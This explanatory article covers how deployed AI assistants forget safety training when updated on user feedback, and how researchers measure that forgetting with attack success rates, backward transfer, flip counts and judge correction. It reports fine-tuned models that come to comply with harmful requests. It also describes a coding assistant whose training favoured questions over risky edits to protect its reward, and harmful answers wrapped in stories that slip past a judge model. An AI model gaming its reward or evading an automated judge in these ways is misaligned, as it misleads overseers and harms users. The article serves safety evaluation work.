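# Measuring what deployed assistants forget when updated on new feedback

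## Updating an assistant on user feedback, and what it can forget

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model that a company has trained first to predict text, then to answer requests, and then to answer them the way people prefer while declining harmful ones. Training usually continues after release, as companies collect users' reactions and train the assistant on them. Each round of training after release is an update. An update changes the same numbers inside the model that store what it learned before, so the assistant can get better at whatever the new feedback favours and worse at something it was trained to do earlier, such as refusing to help with fraud. Researchers call this decline forgetting and express it as negative backward transfer, where backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier objectives.

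### From pretraining to the first update

To build an assistant, a developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. The pretrained model has learned a great deal but is not yet an assistant. Given "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", it may well continue with a second question, because web pages often list questions one after another.

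Supervised fine-tuning fixes this. The developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and safety training often starts with these.

Good answers are expensive to write, and most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the best one, so preference training uses these choices. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model. This is a second network, often a language model with a new output layer, that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. The usual training rule treats the gap between two scores as the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and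 training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Pairs that the model already separates well produce only small further updates.

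Commercial training combines many signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several for ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (the company's written statement of intended behaviour), and whether users like them. Their relative weights shape the resulting assistant.

Companies keep updating an assistant after they release it. OpenAI counted five major updates to its model GPT-4o in roughly a year, including one in April 2025 that it withdrew within days because the model flattered its users. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its assistant much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes updating a coding assistant from user responses as often as every five hours and running test suites on each new version before release.

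A developer can update an assistant without changing its original weights by using low-rank adapters (LoRA). The developer freezes the original weight matrices and trains two thin matrices for each one selected, and the model adds their product to the frozen matrix when it runs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The assistant can still forget, because its behaviour depends on the sum of the frozen matrix and the adapter's product, but the developer can later remove the adapter.

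### What users' reactions reveal

A thumbs up or down is one bit of information about a whole answer. It doesn't show what the user liked or disliked, or what a better answer would have looked like. Few users give any such feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model at Meta from the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages got one. The hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and companionable chat, and users often added one as a friendly way to end a conversation. The reward model learned to distinguish messages with a heart from messages without one, although a missing heart mostly means that the user did not bother to add it.

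Asking users to choose between two answers removes some of this noise. Both answers respond to the same request from the same person, so a good mood or an easy question cannot favour one of them. DPO also needs data in this form. However, the choice does not show whether either answer was good, and a user who does not know the subject may well prefer an answer that is confident but wrong.

Edits are more informative because the user supplies the corrected text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* treats them as a natural form of feedback in the logs of writing and coding assistants. The developer can train on the edited version directly or use the amount of editing as a penalty. However, the logs don't show when a user gave up on the assistant and wrote the text alone. Edits can also mislead in subtler ways. Jackson and colleagues based part of their reward on the code changes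 their assistant made. Training then favoured clarifying questions over risky changes, because code the assistant never wrote could not lower its reward. The share of responses that included code edits fell until they changed the reward.

The most plentiful feedback is what users type in reply to the assistant. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 real conversations and sorted users' reactions into praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error (with or without a correction) and asking for clarification. In later turns, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. Written comments contain information that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that when a model is given the user's comment while revising an answer, a larger share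 of the improvements concern substance rather than style. But comments are also ambiguous. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort every user turn into six categories, it matched the human label only 49% of the time.

Praise in their logs also raises a safety concern, because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than random ones. Closer inspection showed that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. All these forms of feedback share this limit because they come only from the user. A person who wants a forged reference is pleased to get one, but the landlord who receives it has no way to rate the response.

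### Catastrophic forgetting

Forgetting in neural networks became a research problem in 1989 through connectionism, a school of psychology that explains the mind using networks of simple units. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on 17 sums involving two. After one round of this training, the network could no longer answer the first set. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. Roger Ratcliff found much the same in 1990 with networks trained to recognise items they had seen before. People also forget some old material when they learn new material, but far less abruptly. The abrupt loss in networks became known as catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

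Networks forget in this way because they store each fact, such as "4 + 1 = 5", across many weights that also help store other facts. Training on the twos changes the weights to reduce error on the twos, without measuring the damage to the ones. Networks that received old and new material mixed together learned both. This is still the reasoning behind replay, in which a developer mixes examples from earlier training into the new data.

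### Losing safety to harmless data

Safety training turned out to be easy to lose this way. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on ordinary public datasets of harmless instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5.

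| Model | Harmless dataset | Rate before | Rate after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes, catastrophic forgetting of the safety training and a tension between being helpful and being harmless. These can act together because practically every example in such a dataset is a request followed by a helpful answer. Training therefore pushes the model towards answering, with no examples of refusal to counteract this.

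Researchers still disagree about why so little fine-tuning is enough to undo safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects the proposed explanations, including that safety training mostly governs the first few words of an answer, that it occupies a small fraction of the weights, and that trouble arises when the new data resemble the safety data. Another popular idea is that a few unusual examples do the damage by pulling the weights directly against safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the model complied with about 76% of harmful requests, up from 6.2%. When they used one of two selection methods to pick the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, compliance still reached 52.7%. Conflicting examples therefore worsen the collapse but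 aren't necessary for it. The team trained aggressively, making five passes at two and a half times the learning rate that Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2 in their main runs. Some of the collapse is probably general damage, since the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% in the main experiment.

Data from user feedback probably has the same gap. Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses that Liu and colleagues sampled from chat logs, so an update on such conversations contains little that would preserve refusals. However, neither fine-tuning experiment used real user feedback, and a company can add safety examples and test before release. The figures show how easily a model loses its safety training when nobody protects it, but they don't estimate how much a public assistant loses in an ordinary update.

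### Two error rates

Most later work reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies:

ASR = harmful requests complied with ÷ harmful requests tested

Its counterpart is the over-refusal rate:

Over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests tested

The harmless requests are most useful when they sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", because hardly any assistant refuses requests that sound harmless.

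Suppose a company prepares two candidate updates of one assistant and tests each on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Harmful requests complied with | ASR | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1% | 80 | 40% |
| B | 60 | 30% | 2 | 1% |

The company would release A if it measured only ASR, even though A refuses two in five ordinary questions, and it would release B if it measured only over-refusal, even though B helps with three in ten harmful requests. If the assistant in use scores 5% on both measures, then each candidate has forgotten something, but either measure alone would make one of them look like an improvement.

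ASR also depends on how responses are judged. Qi and colleagues count only the worst score on a five-point scale, while Guo and colleagues have GPT-4o mini decide whether a response is unsafe, so 31.8% from one can't be compared with 76% from the other. A low ASR can also result from a model being too degraded to give a harmful answer. In the 2023 experiments, more passes over Alpaca did not keep raising the harmfulness rate, probably because the overtrained model had become bad at answering requests, including harmful ones.

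### Four ways to get the same drop

The test records only what the assistant wrote, so a rise in ASR after an update does not show why the behaviour changed. The simplest explanation is that the update overwrote the old behaviour, as the twos overwrote the ones. In that case, the weights no longer produce the refusals they once did, and the developer has to train the behaviour again.

But the behaviour may still be there, even if the usual requests no longer bring it out. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, called this spurious forgetting. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, showed this clearly with invented biographies. They taught a model facts about two groups of fictitious people, then trained it only on new people. Recall of one old group collapsed, partly returned as this training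 continued, and then declined slowly. Since the old facts never reappeared in training, whatever returned must have survived the collapse. A single accuracy score taken at the lowest point could not have separated this temporary loss from the lasting loss seen in the slow decline.

That result concerned facts and may not carry over to refusals, which are habits of response. For safety, Guo and colleagues provide separate evidence. After their 100 harmless examples, they brought ASR back to 0% with just 10 safety examples. Starting the model's answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" also helped, cutting ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one of their models. The apology result is weaker evidence that refusals were hidden rather than erased, because almost any language model that begins with an apology will go on to refuse. The recovery with 10 examples is better evidence, though its strength depends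 on how many examples a model with no safety training would need to reach the same point. Until the assistant is repaired, a hidden refusal protects its users no better than an erased one. The distinction matters for repair, because hidden refusals can be restored with little training, while erased ones may need much more.

A third possibility is that the new feedback conflicts with the old objective. Meta's heart-emoji reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users seldom send hearts to an assistant that refuses them. Han and colleagues kept a separate safety reward in training at an unchanged weight, but the safety score still fell when they added the reward for hearts. The drop can't be explained by a lack of safety training, since that training continued. Filtering the offending examples out of the reward model's data barely helped. When two objectives conflict, replaying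 old examples only changes the balance between them, and someone at the company has to decide which objective takes priority.

Finally, the developer may have changed its mind about what the assistant should do. Suppose an assistant used to refuse all questions about medicine doses, and its developer decides that it should answer them. After the update, a test written for the old policy counts every such answer as a failure, even though the training did what the developer wanted. No experiment on the model can detect this, so evaluators need a dated record of the intended behaviour, such as a version of the Model Spec from before the update. The remedy is to rewrite the test rather than change the model.

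## How forgetting and backward transfer are calculated

To calculate forgetting, a developer tests the assistant on the same objectives after every stage of training and compares the scores. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, arranged such scores in a performance matrix R, which has since become standard. Each row is a training stage and each column is an objective, so R(i, j) is the score on objective j after stage i. They worked with small networks that recognised images, but the matrix suits any score a developer can measure repeatedly.

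The matrix below uses invented numbers for an assistant that goes through safety training and then two updates on user feedback, A and B. Every score is a percentage. The safety score is the share of harmful test requests that the assistant declines, or 100% minus the ASR.

| After stage | Safety | Feedback A | Feedback B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety training | 96 | 71 | 65 |
| 2. Update on feedback A | 97 | 80 | 68 |
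| 3. Update on feedback B | 84 | 83 | 79 |

The diagonal (96, 80, 79) shows the assistant's score on each objective immediately after training on it. Entries below the diagonal show its scores on those objectives after later training, and entries above the diagonal show its scores on objectives it has not yet trained on.

### Backward transfer and peak-to-final forgetting

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define backward transfer as the average difference between an objective's final score and its diagonal score:

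BWT = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summing over i = 1 to T − 1

T is the number of stages. The sum leaves out the last objective, because no training has followed it. In the example, safety contributes 84 − 96 = −12 and feedback A contributes 83 − 80 = +3, so backward transfer is (−12 + 3)/2 = −4.5.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, start from the best score at any earlier stage instead of the diagonal score:

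Forgetting of objective j = max R(l, j) over l = 1 to T − 1, minus R(T, j)

A positive forgetting value means a loss. Safety had a best earlier score of 97 and finished at 84, so its forgetting is 97 − 84 = 13. Feedback A had a best earlier score of 80 and finished at 83, so its forgetting is 80 − 83 = −3. The average of the two is 5.0.

The two measures differ whenever a task's score rises after the stage in which the model learned it. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task with accuracies of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Backward transfer shows a loss of 0.2, from 0.7 to 0.5, while the peak measure shows a loss of 0.3, because it starts from the highest accuracy, 0.8.

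The peak measure tends to overestimate forgetting, especially for assistants that are updated often. Every score contains some random error, and the highest of many scores is usually too high by chance. Suppose an assistant never changes and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten earlier scores will on average be about 1.5 points above the true score, and the formula will count that difference as forgetting even though none occurred. The overestimate grows with the number of tests, and a company that updates every few hours would run far more than ten.

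Papers also use the same name for different formulas, so anyone comparing backward transfer between two papers has to check the formulas first. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware detection, calculates backward transfer by averaging over every later stage, not only the last. In the example, that is the average of +1 (safety after stage 2), −12 (safety after stage 3) and +3 (feedback A after stage 3), or −2.7.

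### What averaging conceals

The assistant in the example went from complying with 4% of harmful requests to complying with 16%. The values −4.5 and 5.0 don't look alarming, partly because the better score on feedback A offset some of this change in the average. That better score would not reduce the harm to anyone hurt by one of the extra harmful answers.

The more updates an assistant has had, the more the average dilutes a single loss. Suppose the company had made ten feedback updates before the latest one and all ten scores had held steady. Safety would be one of 11 earlier objectives, and the same 12-point fall would give a backward transfer of −12/11, or about −1.1. Averaging whole rows of the matrix hides losses even more. The mean of the three columns rose from 81.7 to 82.0 in the update that lowered safety by 13 points.

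The safety column therefore needs reporting by itself, next to a column for over-refusal.

A model can also avoid forgetting by learning very little. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. When they gave every task its own small network, backward transfer was zero because training on later tasks couldn't change earlier networks, but accuracy averaged only 56%. A single network trained on all the tasks in shuffled order reached 83%. The same network trained on the tasks in sequence reached 53%, with a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes over each task instead of one, its accuracy fell to 43% and its backward transfer to −40 points.

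Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a second measure, intransigence, to identify models that fail to learn. It is the score of a reference model trained on all the data together, minus the diagonal score. If the reference model scored 84 on feedback B, the assistant in the example would have an intransigence of 84 − 79 = 5 points. An update that changed nothing would have no forgetting but high intransigence.

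### Counting flips

Gains and losses also cancel within a single column. An assistant that starts helping with 30 harmful requests and stops helping with 30 others has the same ASR as before.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the two movements separately. They compare each question's result before and after training and sort it into one of four groups:

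| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Retention | Forgetting |
| **Wrong before** | Backward transfer | Non-acquisition |

Forgetting is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong after the update, and backward transfer is the share that went from wrong to right. This definition of backward transfer is narrower than Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's, which also counts losses. Subtracting backward transfer from forgetting gives the overall fall in accuracy.

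They argue for counting this way because pieces of knowledge aren't interchangeable. If a model forgets one American president and learns another, its average score stays the same, but it can no longer answer questions about the first. The average is a good summary only when test items are interchangeable, and harmful requests differ from each other at least as much as presidents do.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after some stage of training. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate (moderate means 10% to 20% of questions). It tended to be worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, and worse after training on a narrow subject such as code than after training on a mixture. Most of these comparisons concern knowledge from pretraining, so they don't show how much training would worsen an assistant's refusals.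 The researchers ran safety tests only where both models in a pair had already learned to follow instructions, because a purely pretrained model needs sample answers in its prompt to answer in the right format, and sample answers to harmful requests would influence its behaviour.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some flips come from guessing. A model that never knew the answer may guess the right letter before an update and a wrong one afterwards. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many flips guessing causes and subtract them.

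They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. On a four-option test, a guess is wrong three times out of four, so for every three wrong answers there should be one lucky right one. More generally, the share of lucky answers is the share of wrong answers divided by k − 1. To get the expected number of false losses, they multiply the lucky share before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

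Chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Corrected forgetting = observed forgetting − chance forgetting, or zero if that is negative

They illustrate this with a fall from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, and state that 10% raw forgetting becomes about 6% after correction. Their formula actually gives 8%, because the lucky share is 20%/3 = 6.7%, 6.7% × 30% = 2%, and 10% − 2% = 8%. Raw forgetting is also 10% only if no question went from wrong to right. If 5% of questions did, then 15% must have gone from right to wrong, and the corrected figure is 13%.

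Harmon and colleagues explicitly assume that guesses are uniform and that guessing before training is independent of guessing after it. The first assumption is doubtful because a model can often rule out an option or two. The multiplication also needs a stronger form of the second, that a question the model guessed before training has the same 30% chance of being wrong afterwards as any other question. But if the model didn't know an answer before training, it probably still doesn't, and a fresh guess would be wrong 75% of the time. Chance forgetting would then be 6.7% × 75% = 5%, not 2%. The formula probably subtracts too little when training teaches the model few new answers.

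As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran each test with at least three random seeds and computed a second measure that counted only the flips on which two seeds agreed. The two measures correlated closely across benchmarks, so the correction seems good enough for ranking training methods by how much they make models forget, though individual percentages are less reliable.

### Negative flips between versions

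Researchers who study software-style regressions in models use the term "negative flip" for a right answer that becomes wrong in a new version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, trace the term to 2021 work on image classifiers and language-processing models. They counted negative flips across six pairs of open models, most of them successive releases with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one answer per question from each model.

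Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Qwen2.5 had answered 1,245 of them correctly, and Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong. To gain 2.1 points overall, Qwen3 must also have corrected about 430 of Qwen2.5's mistakes. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but 277 of 951 correct answers became wrong.

Sheng and Lu divide by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 365/1,245 = 29.3% for the Qwen pair. Harmon and colleagues divide by the total number of questions, which would give 365/3,000 = 12.2%. Both percentages count the same flips, so a reader who missed the change of denominator would think one update was more than twice as damaging as the other. Guessing accounts for part of the total. If every question is treated as having ten options, Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing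 would remove about 3.7 of the 12.2 points.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same Qwen pair had only 31 negative flips among 1,196 correct answers, or 2.6%. Qwen3 was also a new release, not a lightly retrained Qwen2.5, so a small update on user feedback would probably flip fewer answers.

Some researchers train models to reduce negative flips as well as measuring them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a way to preserve the correct label's lead over other labels when an image classifier learns new categories. Protecting the old categories can make the classifier worse at the new ones, which is another example of intransigence. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses a problem closer to over-refusal. It limits how many previously correct answers models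 may lose when they learn to decline unanswerable questions.

### Noise in refusals

The correction for guessing doesn't apply to refusals, because a harmful request has no list of k options, so a model has no fixed 1/k chance of refusing by luck. A model that has lost its safety training may comply with nearly every request for insults and still refuse nearly every request about explosives.

Refusals do vary randomly in a different way. An assistant usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can get a refusal in one run and help in the next. If a request gets an unsafe answer with probability p, the chance that exactly one of two runs of the same model gives an unsafe answer is 2p(1 − p). This is about 4% when p is 2% and 50% when p is 50%, so borderline requests produce most of the noise.

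The simplest way to measure this is to run the unchanged assistant twice on the whole test and count how many results flip. Suppose 43 of 1,000 harmful requests go from safe to unsafe between the two runs and 45 go the other way, for a total of 88 flips. If comparing the old version with the updated one then gives 100 flips, that is 12 more than the old version produced without an update.

A more thorough method is to ask each question several times and compare the rates of correct answers. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. It then applied a test from clinical psychology that checks whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. When Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each answered once in their most predictable setting, 329 questions flipped between the two models. The test classed 83 of these, about a quarter, as noise. It also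 found 179 questions on which the rate had changed but the single answers had not.

Those figures are rough. Cacioli gives two different totals for the Llama questions that reliably changed, 426 and 591. The test also uses one threshold for all questions, which is too lenient for borderline ones. For the Llama pair, a difference of two correct answers in ten counts as a reliable change. But if a model gets a question right half the time, two runs of it will differ by at least that much about half the time, even without an update. So noise probably accounts for more than a quarter of the 329 flips.

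The paper includes a useful safeguard, which is to shuffle the version labels and count how many "reliable" changes remain. For the Qwen pair, 254 questions appeared to get worse, but shuffling alone could produce up to 299, so there is no good evidence that more questions got worse than chance would produce.

### Testing whether a net loss is real

A developer who knows the noise level can work out how many flips to discount. A separate calculation shows whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain.

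Take an assistant that complied with 200 of 1,000 harmful requests before an update and with 220 afterwards. Both versions answered the same requests, and 60 answers went from safe to unsafe while 40 went from unsafe to safe. The net loss is 20 requests, or 2 percentage points. With b harmful flips, c beneficial flips and n requests, its standard error is:

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n = √(100 − 0.4)/1,000 ≈ 1 percentage point

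A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 0 to 4 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, computes the probability that 100 fair coin tosses would split 60 to 40 or more unevenly. The usual approximation gives 4.6% and the exact calculation gives 5.7%. These fall on either side of the conventional 5% limit, so the release decision shouldn't depend on which one the developer happened to use. A sensible response is to test more requests.

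Pairing helps because the 900 requests with unchanged results drop out of the comparison. If the company had used a different set of 1,000 requests for each version, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points, and a 2-point loss would have been indistinguishable from noise. The standard error is also smaller when fewer results flip. An update with 21 harmful flips and one beneficial flip has the same net loss of 2 points, but its standard error is under half a point, so the evidence of damage is very strong.

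This calculation treats the 1,000 requests as independent. Many safety tests contain the same request in several wordings, and an update may change the results for all of those wordings together. If the set contained 100 requests in ten wordings each, and the results for all ten wordings of a request always changed together, the standard error would be 3.2 points. Cacioli cites 2024 work that adjusts standard errors for such clusters.

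The calculation also applies only to the one model that was tested. Training again on the same feedback in a different random order would produce a somewhat different assistant, perhaps a safer one. A developer deciding whether to release this version can ignore this variation, but a researcher who claims that one training method causes less forgetting than another needs several training runs of each.

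### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody reads thousands of answers after each update, so another language model usually decides whether an answer is unsafe. Suppose this judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones. If the true ASR is 5%, the measured ASR is:

0.90 × 5% + 0.04 × 95% = 8.3%

If the true ASR then rises to 10%, the measured figure becomes 12.6%. The judge has turned a 5-point rise into one of 4.3 points, which is a tolerable error. As long as its two error rates stay fixed, a developer who knows them can recover the true value:

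True ASR = (measured ASR − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The problem becomes serious when the update changes the judge's error rates. An assistant trained on user feedback may start explaining its refusals at length and mentioning the dangerous subject as it does so. If that raises the judge's false alarms from 4% to 8%, the measured ASR rises from 8.3% to 12.1% even though the assistant is as safe as before. An update can also hide a loss of safety. If the updated assistant wraps harmful instructions in a story and the judge now catches only 45% of them, the true ASR could double from 5% to 10% while the measured ASR falls from 8.3% to 8.1%.

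Harmon and colleagues found a milder version of this on knowledge tests. Some models trained on code stored the correct answer in a variable and printed it, and the program that looked for a letter marked them wrong. Others answered with a number instead of a letter. When the researchers used a language model to extract the answers, the worst outlier's apparent forgetting shrank, though the overall pattern stayed the same. Specialised pretrained models also appeared to lose a lot of knowledge when given a chat-style prompt without examples, but much of that loss disappeared once the prompt showed the format.

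The best protection against the judge's errors is to have people label a random sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version wrote them. The sample has to include answers the judge called safe, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal harm the judge missed. The judge must also stay the same from one update to the next, or changes in the judge will look like changes in the assistant.

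### Rare harms

The most serious failures are often the rarest, and a test of ordinary size can easily miss them. If an assistant gives no unsafe answers to 1,000 independent requests, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 0.3%, because zero failures in n independent trials puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n.

Detecting a rise is harder than setting a limit. This table shows how many requests per version a company needs for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the ASR at the usual 5% significance level, if the two versions are tested on separate requests.

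| ASR before | ASR after | Requests needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Testing both versions on the same requests lowers these numbers. In the best case, where the update never makes an unsafe answer safe, about 7,900 requests are enough for the last row. Random flips between safe and unsafe answers, in both directions, increase the number needed.

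Judge errors matter much more at rates this low. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, only about one flagged answer in 12 is a real failure. People have to check the flagged answers before anyone can say whether the rate has changed.

Developers can observe more failures by choosing requests that are especially likely to cause them. This makes a loss easier to detect, but the resulting ASR no longer estimates how often users encounter the failure. To estimate that, developers need to know how common each kind of request is in real use. Reweighting by user group raises the same problem.

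### Preference margins

Answers can't be marked right or wrong for a preference such as a liking for short answers, so researchers often take a fixed pair of answers, one that people chose and one that they rejected, and measure how strongly the model favours the chosen one. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* to follow a model through two rounds of DPO, and found results ranging from partial loss of the first preference to an improvement in it.

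For each pair, they take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each answer and subtract the rejected answer's from the chosen one's. Call the result the gap. The preference margin compares the model's gap with that of a frozen reference model:

Preference margin = β × (gap of the model − gap of the reference model)

The constant β comes from DPO, where it controls how close training keeps the model to its reference. A positive margin means the model favours the chosen answer more than the reference does, and a margin of zero means they favour it equally.

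During training, DPO's reference is the model from before the current round, so it changes every round. For evaluation, Bhandari and colleagues always use the original model as the reference. The next table shows why, using invented numbers for one pair and β = 0.1.

| Model | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Gap | Margin against original model | Margin against start of round |
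|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −42 | −40 | −2 | 0 | |
| After round 1 | −38 | −41 | +3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After round 2 | −40 | −41 | +1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Against the original model, the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The assistant lost two-fifths of its first-round gain in the second round, but it still favours the chosen answer. With the moving reference, the margins are 0.5 and then −0.2, which wrongly suggests that the second round more than erased the first round's gain. These two margins have different zero points, so their difference is meaningless. The moving reference resets every pair's margin to exactly zero just before the second round, however much the model learned in the first.

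Relative preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, counting ties as half, so the original model scores 50% by definition. It measures how often the gap has increased from the original model's, but is easily misread as the share of pairs on which the updated model prefers the chosen answer. If the gap on a pair falls from +10 to +8, the pair counts against the updated model, even though that model still gives the chosen answer about 3,000 times the probability of the rejected one. A pair whose gap rises from −10 to −5 counts in the updated model's favor, although the model still strongly prefers the rejected answer.

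An average margin can hide opposite changes, just as an average safety score can, so Bhandari and colleagues also track each pair separately. For this they leave out the reference model and use the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), because a total over the whole answer depends heavily on its length. They subtract the gap after the second round from the gap after the first, so a positive result means a loss, the opposite of the sign convention for backward transfer. They then sort the pairs into four equal groups by their gap after the first round to see whether the losses occur among strongly or weakly held preferences.

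That last step needs some caution because the pairs with the largest gaps after round one include some that the first round favoured by chance, and their gaps would tend to shrink after almost any further training. Cacioli saw a similar pattern in the Llama comparison, where 105 of the 187 questions with the highest starting accuracy got worse and none improved. Applying the same sorting to a control model that trains further on unrelated data would show how much of the shrinkage to expect anyway.

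Because both answers are fixed, the margin has no run-to-run noise and needs no judge. But it doesn't directly measure what the assistant will write. The model may assign a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one and still produce neither, so a developer who wants to know whether users will notice a decline has to generate answers and score them.

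## How replay and regularisation work as baselines

A 12-point fall in an assistant's safety score after an update could be a poor result or a good one. If training on the same feedback with no protection lowers the score by 40 points, the developer's method has prevented most of the damage. If mixing in a few hundred old examples would have kept the fall to 1 point, the method isn't worth using. To find out, researchers train several versions of the assistant from the same starting point, including comparison versions called baselines, and test them all in the same way.

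### Four models to compare with

The figures in this table are invented. The last column measures how well each version does what the developer wanted the feedback to teach.

| Version | ASR | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged assistant | 5% | 60 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 25% | 75 |
| Plain fine-tuning, matched steps | 27% | 76 |
| Replay | 8% | 70 |
| Joint retraining | 6% | 74 |

The assistant updated with replay scores 3 points lower than the unchanged assistant. Plain fine-tuning on the same feedback, with nothing to protect the earlier training, lowers the score by 20 points. Without that second comparison, the 3-point loss might only mean that the feedback was fairly harmless.

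Replay also adds training steps (single adjustments of the weights), which can change a model whatever the replay examples contain. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, added 500 replay examples to 5,000 new ones, which raised the number of steps per task from 936 to 1,032. They therefore trained a control in which the replay examples took up places in the training batches but did not count towards the loss. Any difference between this control and a replay version comes from what the model learned from the replay examples. Average ASR differed by at most 3.3 points between the control and plain fine-tuning. That is small compared with the effects they were studying, but large enough to hide a 3-point difference between two methods.

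Joint retraining uses all the old and new data together, so the model doesn't learn one after the other. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) treat joint retraining as the upper bound and plain fine-tuning as the lower bound. They divided photographs from ten categories into five tasks of two categories each. Joint retraining reached 92.2% accuracy and plain fine-tuning reached 19.6%, about what a network would score if it recognised only the last two categories it saw.

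Joint retraining also helps show whether an assistant got worse because it forgot its earlier training or because the new feedback conflicts with that training. In the invented table, joint retraining reaches an ASR of 6%, so one model can satisfy the new feedback and still refuse harmful requests, and most of the damage from plain fine-tuning comes from training in sequence. If joint retraining had ended at 20%, the two objectives would conflict, as they did in Meta's experiment with heart emojis. Few companies can afford to retrain jointly for every update, but doing it occasionally would show which problem they have.

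### Equal learning and fair tuning

In the table, replay's ASR is 19 points lower than the matched control's, but replay learned less, gaining 10 points on the new data while the control gained 16. A developer could also reduce learning by stopping plain fine-tuning early. Suppose plain fine-tuning had an ASR of 12% when stopped at a score of 70 on the new data. Replay's advantage at equal learning would then be 4 points.

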